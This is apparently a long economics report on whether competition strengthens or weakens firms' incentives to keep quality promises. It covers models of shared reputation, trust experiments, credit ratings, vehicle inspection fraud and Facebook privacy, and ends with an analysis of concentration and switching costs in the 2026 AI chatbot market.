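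A firm that faces competition in both markets has no such advantage. It charges $10.40 for its first product and needs the entire 40-cent premium to make its promise about that product believable. If it raised that price to back its promise about the second product, rivals would take the first market. Since it would lose both markets after cheating in one, it might as well cheat in both and keep the savings from each.

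Rasmusen therefore concludes that only a firm with a monopoly on at least one product can benefit. This greatly narrows Klein and Leffler's point about diversified firms, because having more products at risk helps only if some of them earn more than is needed to guarantee their own quality.

The spare profit must also be profit that the firm would lose by breaking its promises. If customers would still pay $11 for a low-quality version of the first product, the monopolist needs a price of at least $15.40 to make honesty about that product worthwhile, which leaves only 60 cents a unit to spare. The lowest price at which customers can trust it on the second product is then $10.37, 3 cents below the specialists' price.

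Customers can benefit when a monopolist extends its name in this way, especially if two monopolists compete for the second market and push the price down. They can gain even if the price rises, provided the specialists could previously sell only low quality. Rasmusen's model thus offers a more innocent explanation for a dominant firm moving into a cheap, competitive market and raising the price, which an antitrust authority might suspect is unfair competition.

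Klerman disagrees that the firm needs a monopoly. If customers have a one-in-four chance of catching a firm that cheats on one product, they have about a 44 percent chance of catching one that cheats on two. The lowest price at which customers can trust the firm then falls from $11.60 to about $10.91 for each product, even in competitive markets. The two disagree because Rasmusen assumes that customers detect all cheating, so a second product can't improve detection. In both models, the benefit disappears if customers who dislike one product continue to trust the other.

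Sharing a name works less well when different people control the quality of what it covers. *Collective Brand Reputation*, by Nocke and Strausz, models brands that depend on both a company operating in every market and local businesses in each one, such as a hotel chain with franchisees. Judging the chain by all its hotels gives customers better information about the company that runs it, which strengthens that company's incentive to maintain quality. But each franchisee suffers only part of the damage that a dirty room does to the brand, so it has less reason to clean.

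### When outsiders blame the whole industry

Like those franchisees, rival firms share a reputation when outsiders cannot tell them apart, so misconduct by one reduces trust in all. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, give the example of American shoppers who turned against the "Made in China" label after finding poisons in imported toothpaste, toys and other products.

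Suppose a scandal at any firm would reduce the value of an industry's future profits by $300 million, and a firm can save $40 million by breaking its promise. If there are three equal firms, the one responsible bears $100 million of the loss, so it keeps its promise. If there are ten, it bears only $30 million, so it breaks its promise even though the industry loses $300 million.

If all firms earn the same margin, each bears a fraction of the damage it causes equal to its market share. The average of these fractions, weighted by sales, is the HHI divided by 10,000, so firms in a more concentrated market bear more of the damage on average. In the earlier example of four firms with an HHI of 2,600, this average is 26 percent.

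Even if firms have a strong incentive to be careful on average, a small firm can have a weak one. Suppose one firm's misconduct damages the whole industry's reputation and causes a $300 million loss. A firm with 60 percent of the market would bear $180 million of that loss, so it has a strong reason to be careful. A rival with 2 percent would bear only $6 million, even though its misconduct would do just as much harm to the industry's reputation. A dominant firm therefore cannot protect that shared reputation just by being careful itself if its rivals are careless.

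McQuade and colleagues derive the effect on quality formally. In their model, each of *n* firms chooses how much to produce and how good to make it. Customers know only the average quality, so every firm gets the same price. When one firm raises its quality by a point, it pays the full extra cost on each unit it makes, but the average rises by only 1/n of a point. Let *k* be quality, c′(k) the unit cost of a little more of it, and θ the amount customers would pay for one more point of average quality. Each firm stops improving its product when:

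c′(k) = θ/n

A single firm takes into account the full benefit of better quality, while one of ten equal firms takes into account only a tenth of it. The next table gives an example with θ = $12.

| Firms | Quality chosen | Units sold | Total gain to customers and firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 68 | $6,936 |
| 2 | 3 | 85 | $7,168 |
| 3 | 2 | 90 | $6,750 |
| 6 | 1 | 95 | $6,035 |

*Own calculation from McQuade and colleagues' conditions, assuming a unit cost of k² and a price of 100 + 12k minus the number of units sold.*

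Quality falls with every new firm, but customers benefit from lower prices and larger sales. In this example, the benefit outweighs the loss of quality for a second firm but not for a third. McQuade and colleagues think this pattern is likely, but it depends on how much customers value the promised quality relative to the rest of the product. If a product of zero quality were worth nothing to customers, the single firm would do best.

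Fleckinger, in *Collective Reputation and Market Structure*, also finds that output rises and quality falls as the number of firms grows. In his model, however, the total gain is convex in the number of firms, so each new firm does less harm, or more good, than the one before. The theory is therefore clearer about how carefully firms behave than about how many there should be.

When firms share a reputation, customers also can't tell which one broke its promise. In the ten-firm example, each firm expects future profits of $100 million. If customers could identify and abandon a firm that broke its promise, that firm would lose all $100 million instead of $30 million, so it would keep its promise. Making firms identifiable would thus discipline each of the ten as much as reducing the industry to three anonymous firms. A single firm takes care in these models because customers know whom to blame,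 and several firms could face the same pressure if customers could tell them apart.

Labels that only narrow down which firm made a product can still raise quality. In another version of McQuade and colleagues' model, customers know which country a product comes from but not which firm made it. With the numbers above, twelve firms that share one reputation each choose a quality of 0.5. If labels divide them into four groups of three, each firm chooses a quality of 2. McQuade and colleagues prove that finer labels of this kind raise quality, output, firms' profits and customers' gains.

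In *The Incentive Properties of Collective Reputation*, Mimra, Fleckinger and Zago model producers with different costs of achieving high quality. Buyers recognise some high-quality products and judge all the others by the reputation of their group. In each group, the producers with higher costs free-ride on the rest, so the firms that find a promise most expensive to keep benefit most from the anonymity of a shared name. In a later version, *Collective Quality*, Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago (2024) list expert inspections, certification and regulatory oversight as ways to reveal good products.

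*The Economics of Collective Brands* argues, however, that producers may invest more in quality as members of a collective brand than they would on their own, despite the temptation to free-ride. One possible reason is that a small producer sells too little for customers to learn much about it, while a regional brand sells enough to earn a reputation worth protecting.

Firms can also protect a shared reputation by accepting rules that bind all of them. In 1891, the U.S. Congress, worried about the declining reputation of American meat abroad, sent inspectors to slaughterhouses that prepared meat for export. McQuade and colleagues find that if one country imposes a minimum standard that is not too strict, its exporters' profits rise and those of unregulated exporters elsewhere fall. A firm with a large share of an industry's sales would collect a large share of that benefit, so it may have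 good reason to support regulation that also binds its smaller rivals.

Support for minimum quality standards can look like an attempt to restrict competition. The U.S. Department of Justice opposed such standards for Michigan tart cherries because the board in charge could limit supply by tightening them in years with large crops. McQuade and colleagues accept that if customers did not care about quality, a standard would just reduce output. If customers do care but cannot trace cherries to an orchard, a moderate standard can increase output, because people will pay more for cherries they can trust.

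## What does evidence from other industries show?

In laboratory markets, sellers keep their promises more often when customers have a choice of seller. The evidence from real industries is mixed. Competition has been associated with fewer flight delays and better-stocked supermarkets, but also with generous credit ratings and fraudulent emissions tests. The difference seems to depend largely on whether the paying customer wants the seller to keep the promise.

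### Choosing a seller and choosing a price

Huck, Ruchala and Tyran (2007), in *Pricing and Trust*, separated the freedom to change sellers from price competition in an experiment with 288 people, mostly students. Each market had four buyers and four sellers, who traded for 30 rounds. In each round, a buyer could take a simple product of known quality or pay a price *p* for an experience good. The seller then decided what quality to supply. The payoffs, in points worth 1.5 euro cents each, were:

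| Buyer takes | Seller supplies | Buyer earns | Seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple product | – | 20 | 15 |
| Experience good | High quality | 85 − p | p − 30 |
| Experience good | Low quality | 60 − p | p − 5 |

Supplying low quality saved the seller 25 points per buyer. Everyone could see each seller's full record of high and low quality.

In half of the markets, buyers chose their seller. In the other half, which Huck and colleagues call monopolies, the experimenters randomly assigned each buyer to a seller in every round. Within each half, sellers set their own prices, between 40 and 85 points, in half of the markets, and the experimenters fixed the price at 55 points in the rest. Every market had four sellers, so the experiment tests the effect of letting customers leave a seller but not the effect of having more sellers.

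| Market | Average price | Buyers who chose the experience good | High quality, as a share of experience goods sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned seller, free price | 59.60 | 36% | 60% |
| Assigned seller, fixed price | 55.00 | 51% | 73% |
| Chosen seller, free price | 47.06 | 85% | 80% |
| Chosen seller, fixed price | 55.00 | 90% | 94% |

The two fixed-price rows come close to a direct test of how a distrusted firm's profit affects quality. At a price of 55, whether or not buyers could leave, an honest seller earned 25 points from each buyer who trusted it, and low quality saved 25 points. An assigned buyer who distrusted the seller still bought the simple product from it, so the seller lost only 10 points a round. A buyer with a choice could go to another seller, and the first seller then lost all 25. The share of high quality rose from 73 percent with assigned buyers to 94 percent when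 buyers had a choice, as we would expect from Bar-Isaac's model when *B* falls and nothing else changes.

The free-price markets also support part of Kranton's concern about price competition. Where buyers chose their seller, the average price they paid fell to 40.76 in the second half of the experiment. An honest seller then earned under 11 points on the experience good, less than it earned on the simple product. Buyers also had little reason to study a seller's record, because low quality at that price left them with about 19 points, hardly worse than the 20 they could have had for certain. They bought from the cheapest seller 85 percent of the time and from the seller with the best record only 58 percent of the time. The published version, *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods* (Huck, Lünser and Tyran, 2016), attributes the lower quality mainly to this focus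 on price.

Even so, 80 percent of the experience goods sold in these markets were of high quality, so price competition weakened the incentive without destroying it. The minimum price of 40 may have helped, because it guaranteed an honest seller a margin of 10 points, whereas unlimited undercutting should have driven the price down to 5. In a later version of the study, Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2013) found that quality drops when the experimenters fix the price too low, which also fits the theory of the quality premium.

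Sellers mostly stopped supplying high quality in the last round or two, when they had no more customers to lose. But trust did not unravel back to the first round, as it should have among purely selfish players who all knew when the game would end. Where buyers could choose, almost all were buying the experience good by the last ten rounds. One explanation is that selfish sellers were imitating Mailath and Samuelson's committed type.

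The experiment gives less evidence on whether high prices are worth paying. Where buyers could choose, fixing the price at 55 raised the average seller's earnings from 504 to 758 points but cut the average buyer's from 1,058 to 831. Buyers were therefore better off with cheaper goods, even though they were disappointed more often. In this game, high quality also cost sellers exactly as much as it was worth to buyers, so supplying it did not raise their combined earnings.

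### Credit ratings when a third agency grew

A credit rating is an agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors rely on the rating, but the borrower pays for it and prefers a good grade to an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business. From the late 1990s, a smaller agency, Fitch, grew through mergers and acquisitions. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

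Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave in the same industry as Fitch's market share changed, allowing for trends that affected all industries. They relied on Fitch having grown faster in some industries than in others. Between the first and second halves of their sample, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, water and road transport.

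As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one set of estimates, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P graded as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it graded as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

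Becker and Milbourn tested several alternative explanations. Fitch's market share didn't follow growth in an industry's borrowing or profits. Where Fitch was strong, accounting figures predicted default as well as before, so default hadn't become harder to predict. They also predicted Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market shares alone, so that events later in the period could not influence their measure of competition.

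The market stayed concentrated throughout. If Moody's and S&P shared the rest equally, a rise in Fitch's share from 10 percent to a third would lower the HHI from 4,150 to 3,333, and both figures are far above the American threshold for high concentration. Firms' conduct can therefore change a good deal while their market remains highly concentrated. The direction of the change agrees with Dana and Fong's prediction for a move from two sellers to three.

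Becker and Milbourn think that competition from Fitch reduced the future profits that had made accuracy worthwhile for its rivals, as Klein and Leffler's theory would suggest. Agencies may rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures, so feedback is slow and a large future profit is needed to deter cheating. The theory is harder to reconcile with Moody's revenue, which grew about fivefold between 1997 and 2007. Becker and Milbourn reply that most of the growth came from other products, and that competition could still have made a good reputation less profitable than it would otherwise have been.

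The other explanation is that a third agency let borrowers take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. Becker and Milbourn doubt that borrowers shopped around much for corporate bond ratings, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every publicly issued bond whether or not the borrower paid. Under that policy, a borrower couldn't suppress a bad rating, but the agency would still lose the fee if the borrower refused to pay. So the study can't cleanly separate the effect of thinner margins from that of pressure to please borrowers.

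Economists also dispute the basic finding. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the same market with the same measure of competition. They found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. They conclude that the agencies had not sacrificed their reputations to win business. Fitch may have grown in industries where ratings would have been high anyway.

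Evidence from government debt ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Ratings can therefore move in opposite directions depending on which rival gains share, even when the number of rivals is the same.

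### Emissions tests when the customer wants to pass

Vehicle emissions tests make it easier to tell the two explanations apart, because governments often fix the price. In New York State, private garages test cars for a set fee of about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't undercut one another on the test, so price competition can't reduce their margin on it. But they can compete by passing cars that should fail. The garage has promised the state an honest test, but its customer is the driver, and most of the harm from her exhaust falls on other people.

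In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They found that drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage that was too strict could therefore lose repair work worth far more than the test fee.

With each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, about nine more cars passed in every 10,000 tested, compared with roughly 700 that failed. The effect is small, and a dense neighbourhood might differ from a remote one in many ways. The persuasive part of the study is where the effect appears and where it doesn't:

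- **Fleet garages.** Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a utility, did not pass more cars when they had more neighbours. They had no customers to lose.
- **Luxury cars.** Their owners were less likely than other drivers to change garages, and nearby competition had almost no effect on whether their cars passed.
- **Older cars.** The rules made it easier to cheat on cars built before the 2001 model year, because a mechanic could erase more of the fault data without invalidating the test. Competition raised pass rates for these cars but had almost no effect on newer ones.
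- **New garages.** They were stricter than established garages when they had no neighbours, but their pass rates rose much faster with the number of competitors. They had few regular customers and could not attract new ones with a low price.

In each case the garages' behaviour varies with their customers' readiness to leave, as well as with the number of garages nearby. In Hörner's model, the threat of losing customers to rivals keeps a firm honest, but here it has the opposite effect. If drivers prefer a lenient garage, a garage known to break its promise earns a higher profit, *B*, than one known to keep it, *G*. The future loss in the promise-keeping condition then becomes a gain, and patience makes the firm more willing to cheat. Only the risk of a penalty, such as losing its licence, deters it.

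### What happened when monopolies got a rival

Most garages in New York already had competitors, so Bennett and colleagues could learn little about what happens when a monopoly ends. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) answer that question with data from Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each town and caps the price through public auctions. About half of the markets outside the capital have a single firm.

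Between 2015 and 2024, the government let an additional firm into 13 of these markets. Barahona and colleagues looked at vehicles at least ten years old and compared each vehicle's results at the same station before and after the new firm arrived. The chance of passing the whole inspection rose by almost 10 percentage points. The chance of passing the emissions part rose by about 5 points from 90 percent, so stations failed about half as many vehicles for emissions as before.

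The increase was largest where the existing firm had been a monopolist, and additional rivals increased it little. This would explain the tiny effect in New York, where most garages may have been lenient already. Barahona and colleagues applied Bennett's method to Santiago, a large market with many competitors, and also found almost no effect.

Their model shows why two stations may fail to stay honest even though both would earn more if they did. Suppose a station receives $20 per inspection, and a lenient station attracts two-thirds of drivers when its rival is honest. Leniency carries an expected penalty of $4 per car. The table gives a station's profit per driver in the market.

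| | Rival is honest | Rival is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Station is honest | $10.00 | $6.67 |
| Station is lenient | $10.67 | $8.00 |

*Own illustration of the model.*

Each station earns more by being lenient, whatever its rival does, so they end up with $8 each instead of $10. With an expected penalty of $6, a station would stay honest if it expected its rival to do the same, but both could also end up lenient. Because drivers can't go elsewhere, a monopolist in this market serves all of them either way and earns $20 by being honest, so even a small penalty is enough to keep it honest.

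The Chilean estimates have weaknesses too. They are smaller and less precise if the analysis leaves out each station's trend over time. The government also chose where to add firms, mostly in places where the number of vehicles was growing. The study found that fine-particle pollution rose by about 20 percent after a new firm entered, but some of that increase may have come from the extra vehicles. This is less of a problem for the pass-rate estimates, which compare the same vehicle over time.

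Barahona and colleagues recommend auctioning each local market to one operator, as Ireland, Portugal and Spain do. They see little evidence that customers would suffer. Competition shortened inspections by about a quarter, which could reflect better service or less careful testing, but it did not improve other measures such as cleanliness. Alternatively, they suggest keeping several firms and assigning each driver to one, while letting drivers trade assignments or pay a tax to switch. The HHI would be the same as in an ordinary competitive market, but a station could no longer win customers by being lenient.

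### Flights, supermarkets and other visible services

Competition has often coincided with better service where customers want that service and notice when it is missing. Mazzeo (2003), in *Competition and Service Quality in the U.S. Airline Industry*, found that flights in 2000 were late more often, and by longer, on routes where only one airline flew direct. Matsa (2011), in *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry*, used records collected for the U.S. Consumer Price Index to track which goods were out of stock, and found that competition from Walmart reduced shortages at large supermarket chains by about a third.

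Matsa found that supermarket chains kept their shelves fuller when they competed with Walmart, which fits poorly with the view that quality depends on high margins. Walmart's low prices should have left these chains with less to spend on stock and less to lose from disappointing a shopper. In terms of the promise-keeping condition, the shopper's new alternative seems to have lowered *B* by more than the lower prices reduced *G*. But part of the improvement could be mechanical, because a store that loses customers to Walmart sells out less quickly.

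Neither study tests a promise that customers have to take on trust. A shopper can see the empty shelf before she pays, and a passenger knows by the end of the journey how late she is. Both can see the failure without knowing anything about the firm's efforts, although a passenger may not know whether to blame the airline or the weather. The problem of detecting broken promises, which makes reputation necessary, is therefore mild in both cases.

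Even visible quality does not always improve with competition. Bennett and colleagues mention research that links competition to larger inventories at new-car dealers and supermarkets, and other research that links it to smaller ones at factories and retailers. Holding inventory costs money, and some customers may prefer lower prices to better availability.

### Facebook's promises about privacy

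Facebook may be an example of a firm that kept a promise until its customers had no alternative. Srinivasan (2019), in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*, notes that the company entered a crowded market in 2004, when MySpace was the best-known social network. Facebook presented itself as the more private choice, and an early version of its privacy policy promised not to use cookies to collect private information from users. In 2007 it launched Beacon, which told users' friends about the users' purchases on other websites. After users protested, Facebook made the service optional and later closed it.

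By 2014 Facebook's early rivals had faded, and the company announced that it would use its records of people's visits to other websites to target advertisements. Srinivasan argues that users still cared about privacy but could no longer punish the company. Leaving would have meant losing touch with friends who stayed, a large switching cost. On her account, Facebook used its market power to take more data from users of its free service instead of charging them money.

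The two episodes differ in more than the number of rivals, though. Beacon announced users' purchases to people they knew, while the later tracking took place out of sight. Users may have reacted strongly to Beacon because they could see it, and they might have ignored the later tracking even if MySpace had still been thriving. The history of a single firm isn't enough to separate these explanations. Facebook also sold shares to the public in 2012 and came to depend on mobile advertising. During the same period, many newspapers with plenty of competitors let advertisers track their readers.

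It is also unclear whether Facebook's customers were its users or its advertisers. Users said they wanted privacy, but advertisers supplied the money and benefited from the tracking. More competition for users might have made Facebook more likely to keep its promise, while more competition for advertisers could have led it to break the promise sooner.

### When the payer's wishes do not settle the matter

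A simple rule would explain most of these cases. Competition strengthens the incentive to keep a promise when paying customers want the promised quality and can tell whether they got it, and weakens it when they gain from the breach. Several other studies fit this rule. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2010 paper by Hong and Kacperczyk, who found that competition improved the work of stock analysts. The investors who use analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly and learn fairly quickly whether short-term forecasts were right.

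Liver transplants fit the other half of the rule. Jason Snyder, one of the four economists who studied New York's garages, had earlier found that competing transplant centres exaggerated how sick their patients were, for example by admitting them to intensive care unnecessarily, which moved them up the waiting list. The patients gained from the dishonesty, or would have if other centres had not done the same.

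Insurers' credit ratings are an exception. According to research by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, these ratings became more informative when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, which had been the only major agency rating insurers. One possible reason is that, while weak insurers gain from a lenient agency, strong ones gain from an agency strict enough to distinguish them from the weak. If enough strong insurers are willing to pay for that distinction, a new agency can compete by being stricter.

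Chile's safety checks complicate the rule further. Drivers want brakes that work, yet pass rates for the checks on brakes, lights and steering rose after entry by about as much as those for the emissions tests. A driver who wants a safe car may still want the certificate today, and stations responded to whether she wanted a truthful certificate. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers learn about a fault even when the station passes the car, and then repair it later or drive more carefully, which might be why they found no increase in accidents.

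Customers may also not know or care that a firm has broken a promise. Bennett and colleagues cite research that found more tax avoidance among Chinese manufacturers facing stronger competition. Avoiding tax lowered a firm's costs, but its customers had no particular reason to want it to do so. The rule therefore has to account for misconduct that customers don't ask for.

Volkswagen's emissions fraud belongs to this group. The company fitted its cars with devices that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that used emissions data gathered outside the laboratory for many car models. The researchers found more cheating where competition was fiercer, whether they measured competition by a carmaker's market share or by the number of similar cars a buyer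 could choose instead. Some Volkswagen buyers may well have wanted a clean car, but they could not measure its emissions, so a rival that kept its promise could not easily have won them over.

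## How concentrated is the frontier AI market, and can customers leave?

Estimates of ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market in 2026 range from 31 to 81 percent, depending on whether analysts count users, website visits or sessions. How hard it is to leave a supplier also varies widely, depending on how the customer uses AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can switch to another within a minute, while a company that has organised its work around AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) may need months to replace them.

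### Three ways to count the market

OpenAI's ChatGPT had 81.4 percent of sessions at six chatbots from July to September 2026, according to figures from the marketing agency Graphite, which the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов*. Anthropic's Claude had 6.8 percent, Google's Gemini 5 percent, DeepSeek 4 percent, Grok 1.9 percent and Perplexity 0.9 percent. These shares give an HHI of about 6,700, nearly four times the American threshold for high concentration. Graphite counts a session each time someone opens a chatbot's website or mobile app, and it relies on estimates from Similarweb, which sells internet traffic data. Only 8.8 percent of the traffic came from the United States.

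ChatGPT's lead is much smaller if we count only website visits. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*, Similarweb's figures for May 2026 gave ChatGPT 53.7 percent, Gemini 26.7 percent, Claude nearly 8 percent, DeepSeek 4 percent and Grok about 3 percent. These shares give an HHI of about 3,700. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) describes the market as a three-way race.

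In September, ChatGPT had 30.7 percent of daily users, down from 41.8 percent in January, and Claude had 14.9 percent, up from 1.4 percent, according to figures from the app analytics firm Apptopia published in the newsletter Big Technology. These two shares contribute about 1,160 points to the HHI. If no other app had more users than ChatGPT, the HHI was at most about 2,670.

| Unit | Period | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | HHI |
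|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions on websites and mobile apps | July–September 2026 | 81.4% | 6.8% | 5% | 6,700 |
| Website visits | May 2026 | 53.7% | 8% | 26.7% | 3,700 |
| Daily users of apps | September 2026 | 30.7% | 14.9% | – | 1,160–2,670 |

*Own calculation of the HHI from the published shares.*

### Why the counts disagree

The first two rows both use Similarweb's data, so most of the difference between them must come from mobile apps. In Graphite's March 2026 report, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, websites accounted for only 17 percent of chatbot use worldwide. If that was still true in the summer and ChatGPT had about 55 percent of website visits, it would have needed about 87 percent of app sessions to reach 81.4 percent overall.

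The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figure for Gemini. If Gemini had a quarter of website visits, its website alone would account for more than 4 of its 5 percentage points, leaving it with less than 1 percent of app sessions. Yet Clubic's *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA* reports Google's claim that the Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August. Similarweb may be missing people who reach Gemini through features built into Android phones. Graphite acknowledged in March that it could not independently check the app data.

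Graphite also leaves out desktop apps because it has no reliable data on them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*. According to the same article, Graphite sells services to companies that want to appear in search results and AI answers, so it has an interest in showing that chatbots are popular.

Graphite's figures make ChatGPT twelve times as large as Claude, while Apptopia's make it only twice as large. Apptopia seems to cover more products, including Microsoft's Copilot and Meta's Muse, which would lower ChatGPT's share but not change its ratio to Claude. Apptopia also counts someone who opens an app ten times a day once, while Graphite counts them up to ten times. That difference in counting could explain the whole gap only if ChatGPT's users opened their app almost six times as often as Claude's users open theirs.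 This is unlikely, because Apptopia found that Muse users open their app almost as often as users of either ChatGPT or Claude.

Geography may explain more of the difference. The downloads that Big Technology reports from Apptopia are American, and the user shares may be too, but the United States accounts for less than a tenth of Graphite's sessions. American surveys fall between the two ratios. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that in February 44 percent of adults said they used ChatGPT and 6 percent said they used Claude, a ratio of about seven to one. Surveys in March and April by the research institute Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found that between 3.0 and 4.4 percent of American adults had used Claude in the past week. Claude kept growing after these surveys, so they can't be used to check Apptopia's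 ratio for September.

Even analysts who try to count the same thing can get very different results. BrightEdge, another marketing company, estimates that ChatGPT supplied 95.1 percent of the visits that AI platforms sent to other websites in August. Graphite's estimate for July was 60 percent. The exact HHI from any of these sources is therefore unreliable.

ChatGPT has nevertheless lost share by all three counts. Graphite put it at 89 percent of sessions at the end of 2025, without counting DeepSeek. If DeepSeek were also left out for July to September 2026, ChatGPT's share would be about 85 percent. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that its share had dropped below half by another measure, although it still had more than a billion monthly users.

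### What the counts miss about business customers

Counts of sessions and website visits exclude requests that a company's software sends directly to a model through an application programming interface (API). Yet OpenAI and Anthropic earn much of their money from APIs and coding tools. Narayanan and Kapur note in *Up the Stack* that API sales still supplied most of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, while ChatGPT had long supplied most of OpenAI's. Anthropic's small share of chatbot sessions is therefore a poor guide to its share of the industry's revenue, and an even poorer guide to its share of profit.

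Spending records cover only part of the business market. OpenRouter passes customers' requests on to models from many suppliers, so its records leave out companies that buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider. They also over-represent customers who have already set themselves up to switch easily. Ramp, which provides company cards and bill-payment software, records only its own clients' spending, so its data also leave out employees' use of free chatbots. We can't calculate a reliable HHI for all business customers from either source.

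Companies seem to spread their purchases among suppliers. Mint reported in October 2026 that they use a variety of models and increasingly give some tasks to cheap open-weight models from China, which anyone can download and run. Many had found they did not need the most advanced model for most of their work.

The number of suppliers a company can choose from depends on the task. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count three or perhaps four developers at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and possibly xAI. Three sellers with equal market shares would give an HHI of 3,333. But developers such as DeepSeek and Qwen regularly offer models about as good as the best ones were six months earlier. If three of these developers and the leading three all had equal shares, the HHI would fall to 1,667, below the threshold for high concentration. A company that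 wants to summarise its emails can choose from this wider market, but one whose task only the latest models can do is limited to the frontier developers.

### Have customers moved?

Some market shares have changed quickly. In the spring of 2026, The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* reported that Claude's share of website visits had risen from 2.2 to 6.02 percent in a single month. The companies' conduct may or may not have caused that shift. According to BrightEdge, cited by Clubic, users moved rapidly between chatbots that spring, depending on which had the most advanced model, and they still switch readily.

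However, a company can lose market share without losing customers. According to Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT's sessions grew by 24 percent in the year to September, while total sessions across all six chatbots grew by 37 percent. ChatGPT's share fell because its rivals grew faster from a smaller base. Apptopia also found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent only 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT the following month, so most of them apparently kept using ChatGPT alongside Claude.

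Gemini's gains are also weak evidence that users compare suppliers and leave the worse one. Its share of website visits more than tripled in a year, but The Decoder attributes this at least partly to Google's ability to steer people to Gemini from Android and Google Search. Users can switch because of a default setting even when they have no complaint about their current chatbot.

Most people settle on one chatbot, but many have tried others. More than 80 percent of users in Apptopia's data actively use only one, and another 10 percent use two. *U.S. chatbot use passes 50 percent*, a newsletter's summary of a Pew Research Center survey, reports that about half of American adults use chatbots. The shares of adults who told Pew they ever use each of seven chatbots add up to 116 percent, so the average user has used more than two. PYMNTS (2026) reports that 83 percent of AI users have tried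 ChatGPT and about half have used Gemini.

A person who uses only one chatbot may still be able to leave it. If two chatbots are equally good, she has no reason to keep using both, and if she has tried the other one before, she will find it easier to go back to it. But leaving may be harder if her chatbot has stored her earlier conversations and learned her preferences, or if she has grown attached to the model's manner. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested until the company brought it back.

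### Will one developer take the whole market?

Two legal scholars, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, argue that AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training a frontier model is very expensive, while answering one more question costs little. If C(Q) is the cost of supplying a quantity Q, and two firms would supply Q₁ and Q₂ to reach the same total, then a natural monopoly exists when:

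C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

If training a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $10, one firm can serve 100 million customers for $2 billion. Two firms would need $3 billion to serve the same customers, because each would have to train its own model. Narechania and Sitaraman also worry that a leading firm could use its customers' data to improve its model, which would attract more customers and provide more data. They want governments to consider measures such as price regulation and public alternatives before the market becomes more concentrated.

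Goldstein and Salib reply that followers don't have to spend as much as the leader. Capability rises with computing power as a power law, so each further improvement takes a larger increase in computing power than the last. A developer can therefore spend far more than its rivals and gain only a modest lead. Better algorithms also keep making it cheaper to match an older model. DeepSeek v3, for example, caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o at a much lower cost.

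Goldstein and Salib also think customer data matters less than it used to. Developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. Progress depends on how well engineers design these problems, so a firm with few customers can still compete. They add that some market power may encourage innovation, and suggest that governments should do nothing about it for now.

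Their argument is convincing for customers who can accept a model six months behind, but those who need the best model still have only three or four suppliers. Goldstein and Salib also deliberately leave out vertical integration, in which one company operates at several stages of the industry. This matters for Google, which makes its own chips as well as Gemini and can promote Gemini through its other products.

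### How suppliers could make leaving harder

Narayanan and Kapur agree that no developer is likely to monopolise frontier models. At least three companies make models of similar quality at similar cost, and customers can compare them on hundreds of public tests and use software to redirect requests from one model to another. Competition should therefore push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it, as it does for the two sellers of an identical product described earlier.

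Such thin margins would make it very hard for the industry to recover its investments. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that companies will spend $4–8 trillion on AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that in five years at a net margin of 5 percent, they would need $16–32 trillion in revenue a year. AI developers therefore have a strong reason to sell products that customers find harder to replace than a model, which Narayanan and Kapur call moving "up the stack".

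Enterprise software has earned gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades, partly because companies find it so difficult to replace. An AI supplier can create similar difficulties by storing a company's documents and past conversations, and by adapting its model to the way the company works. A company that switched would have to rebuild all of this, even if the rival's model were just as good. Multi-year contracts and prepaid credits add a financial cost to switching. Employees may also learn to use one supplier's tools so well that they would struggle with another's, or with doing the work unaided.

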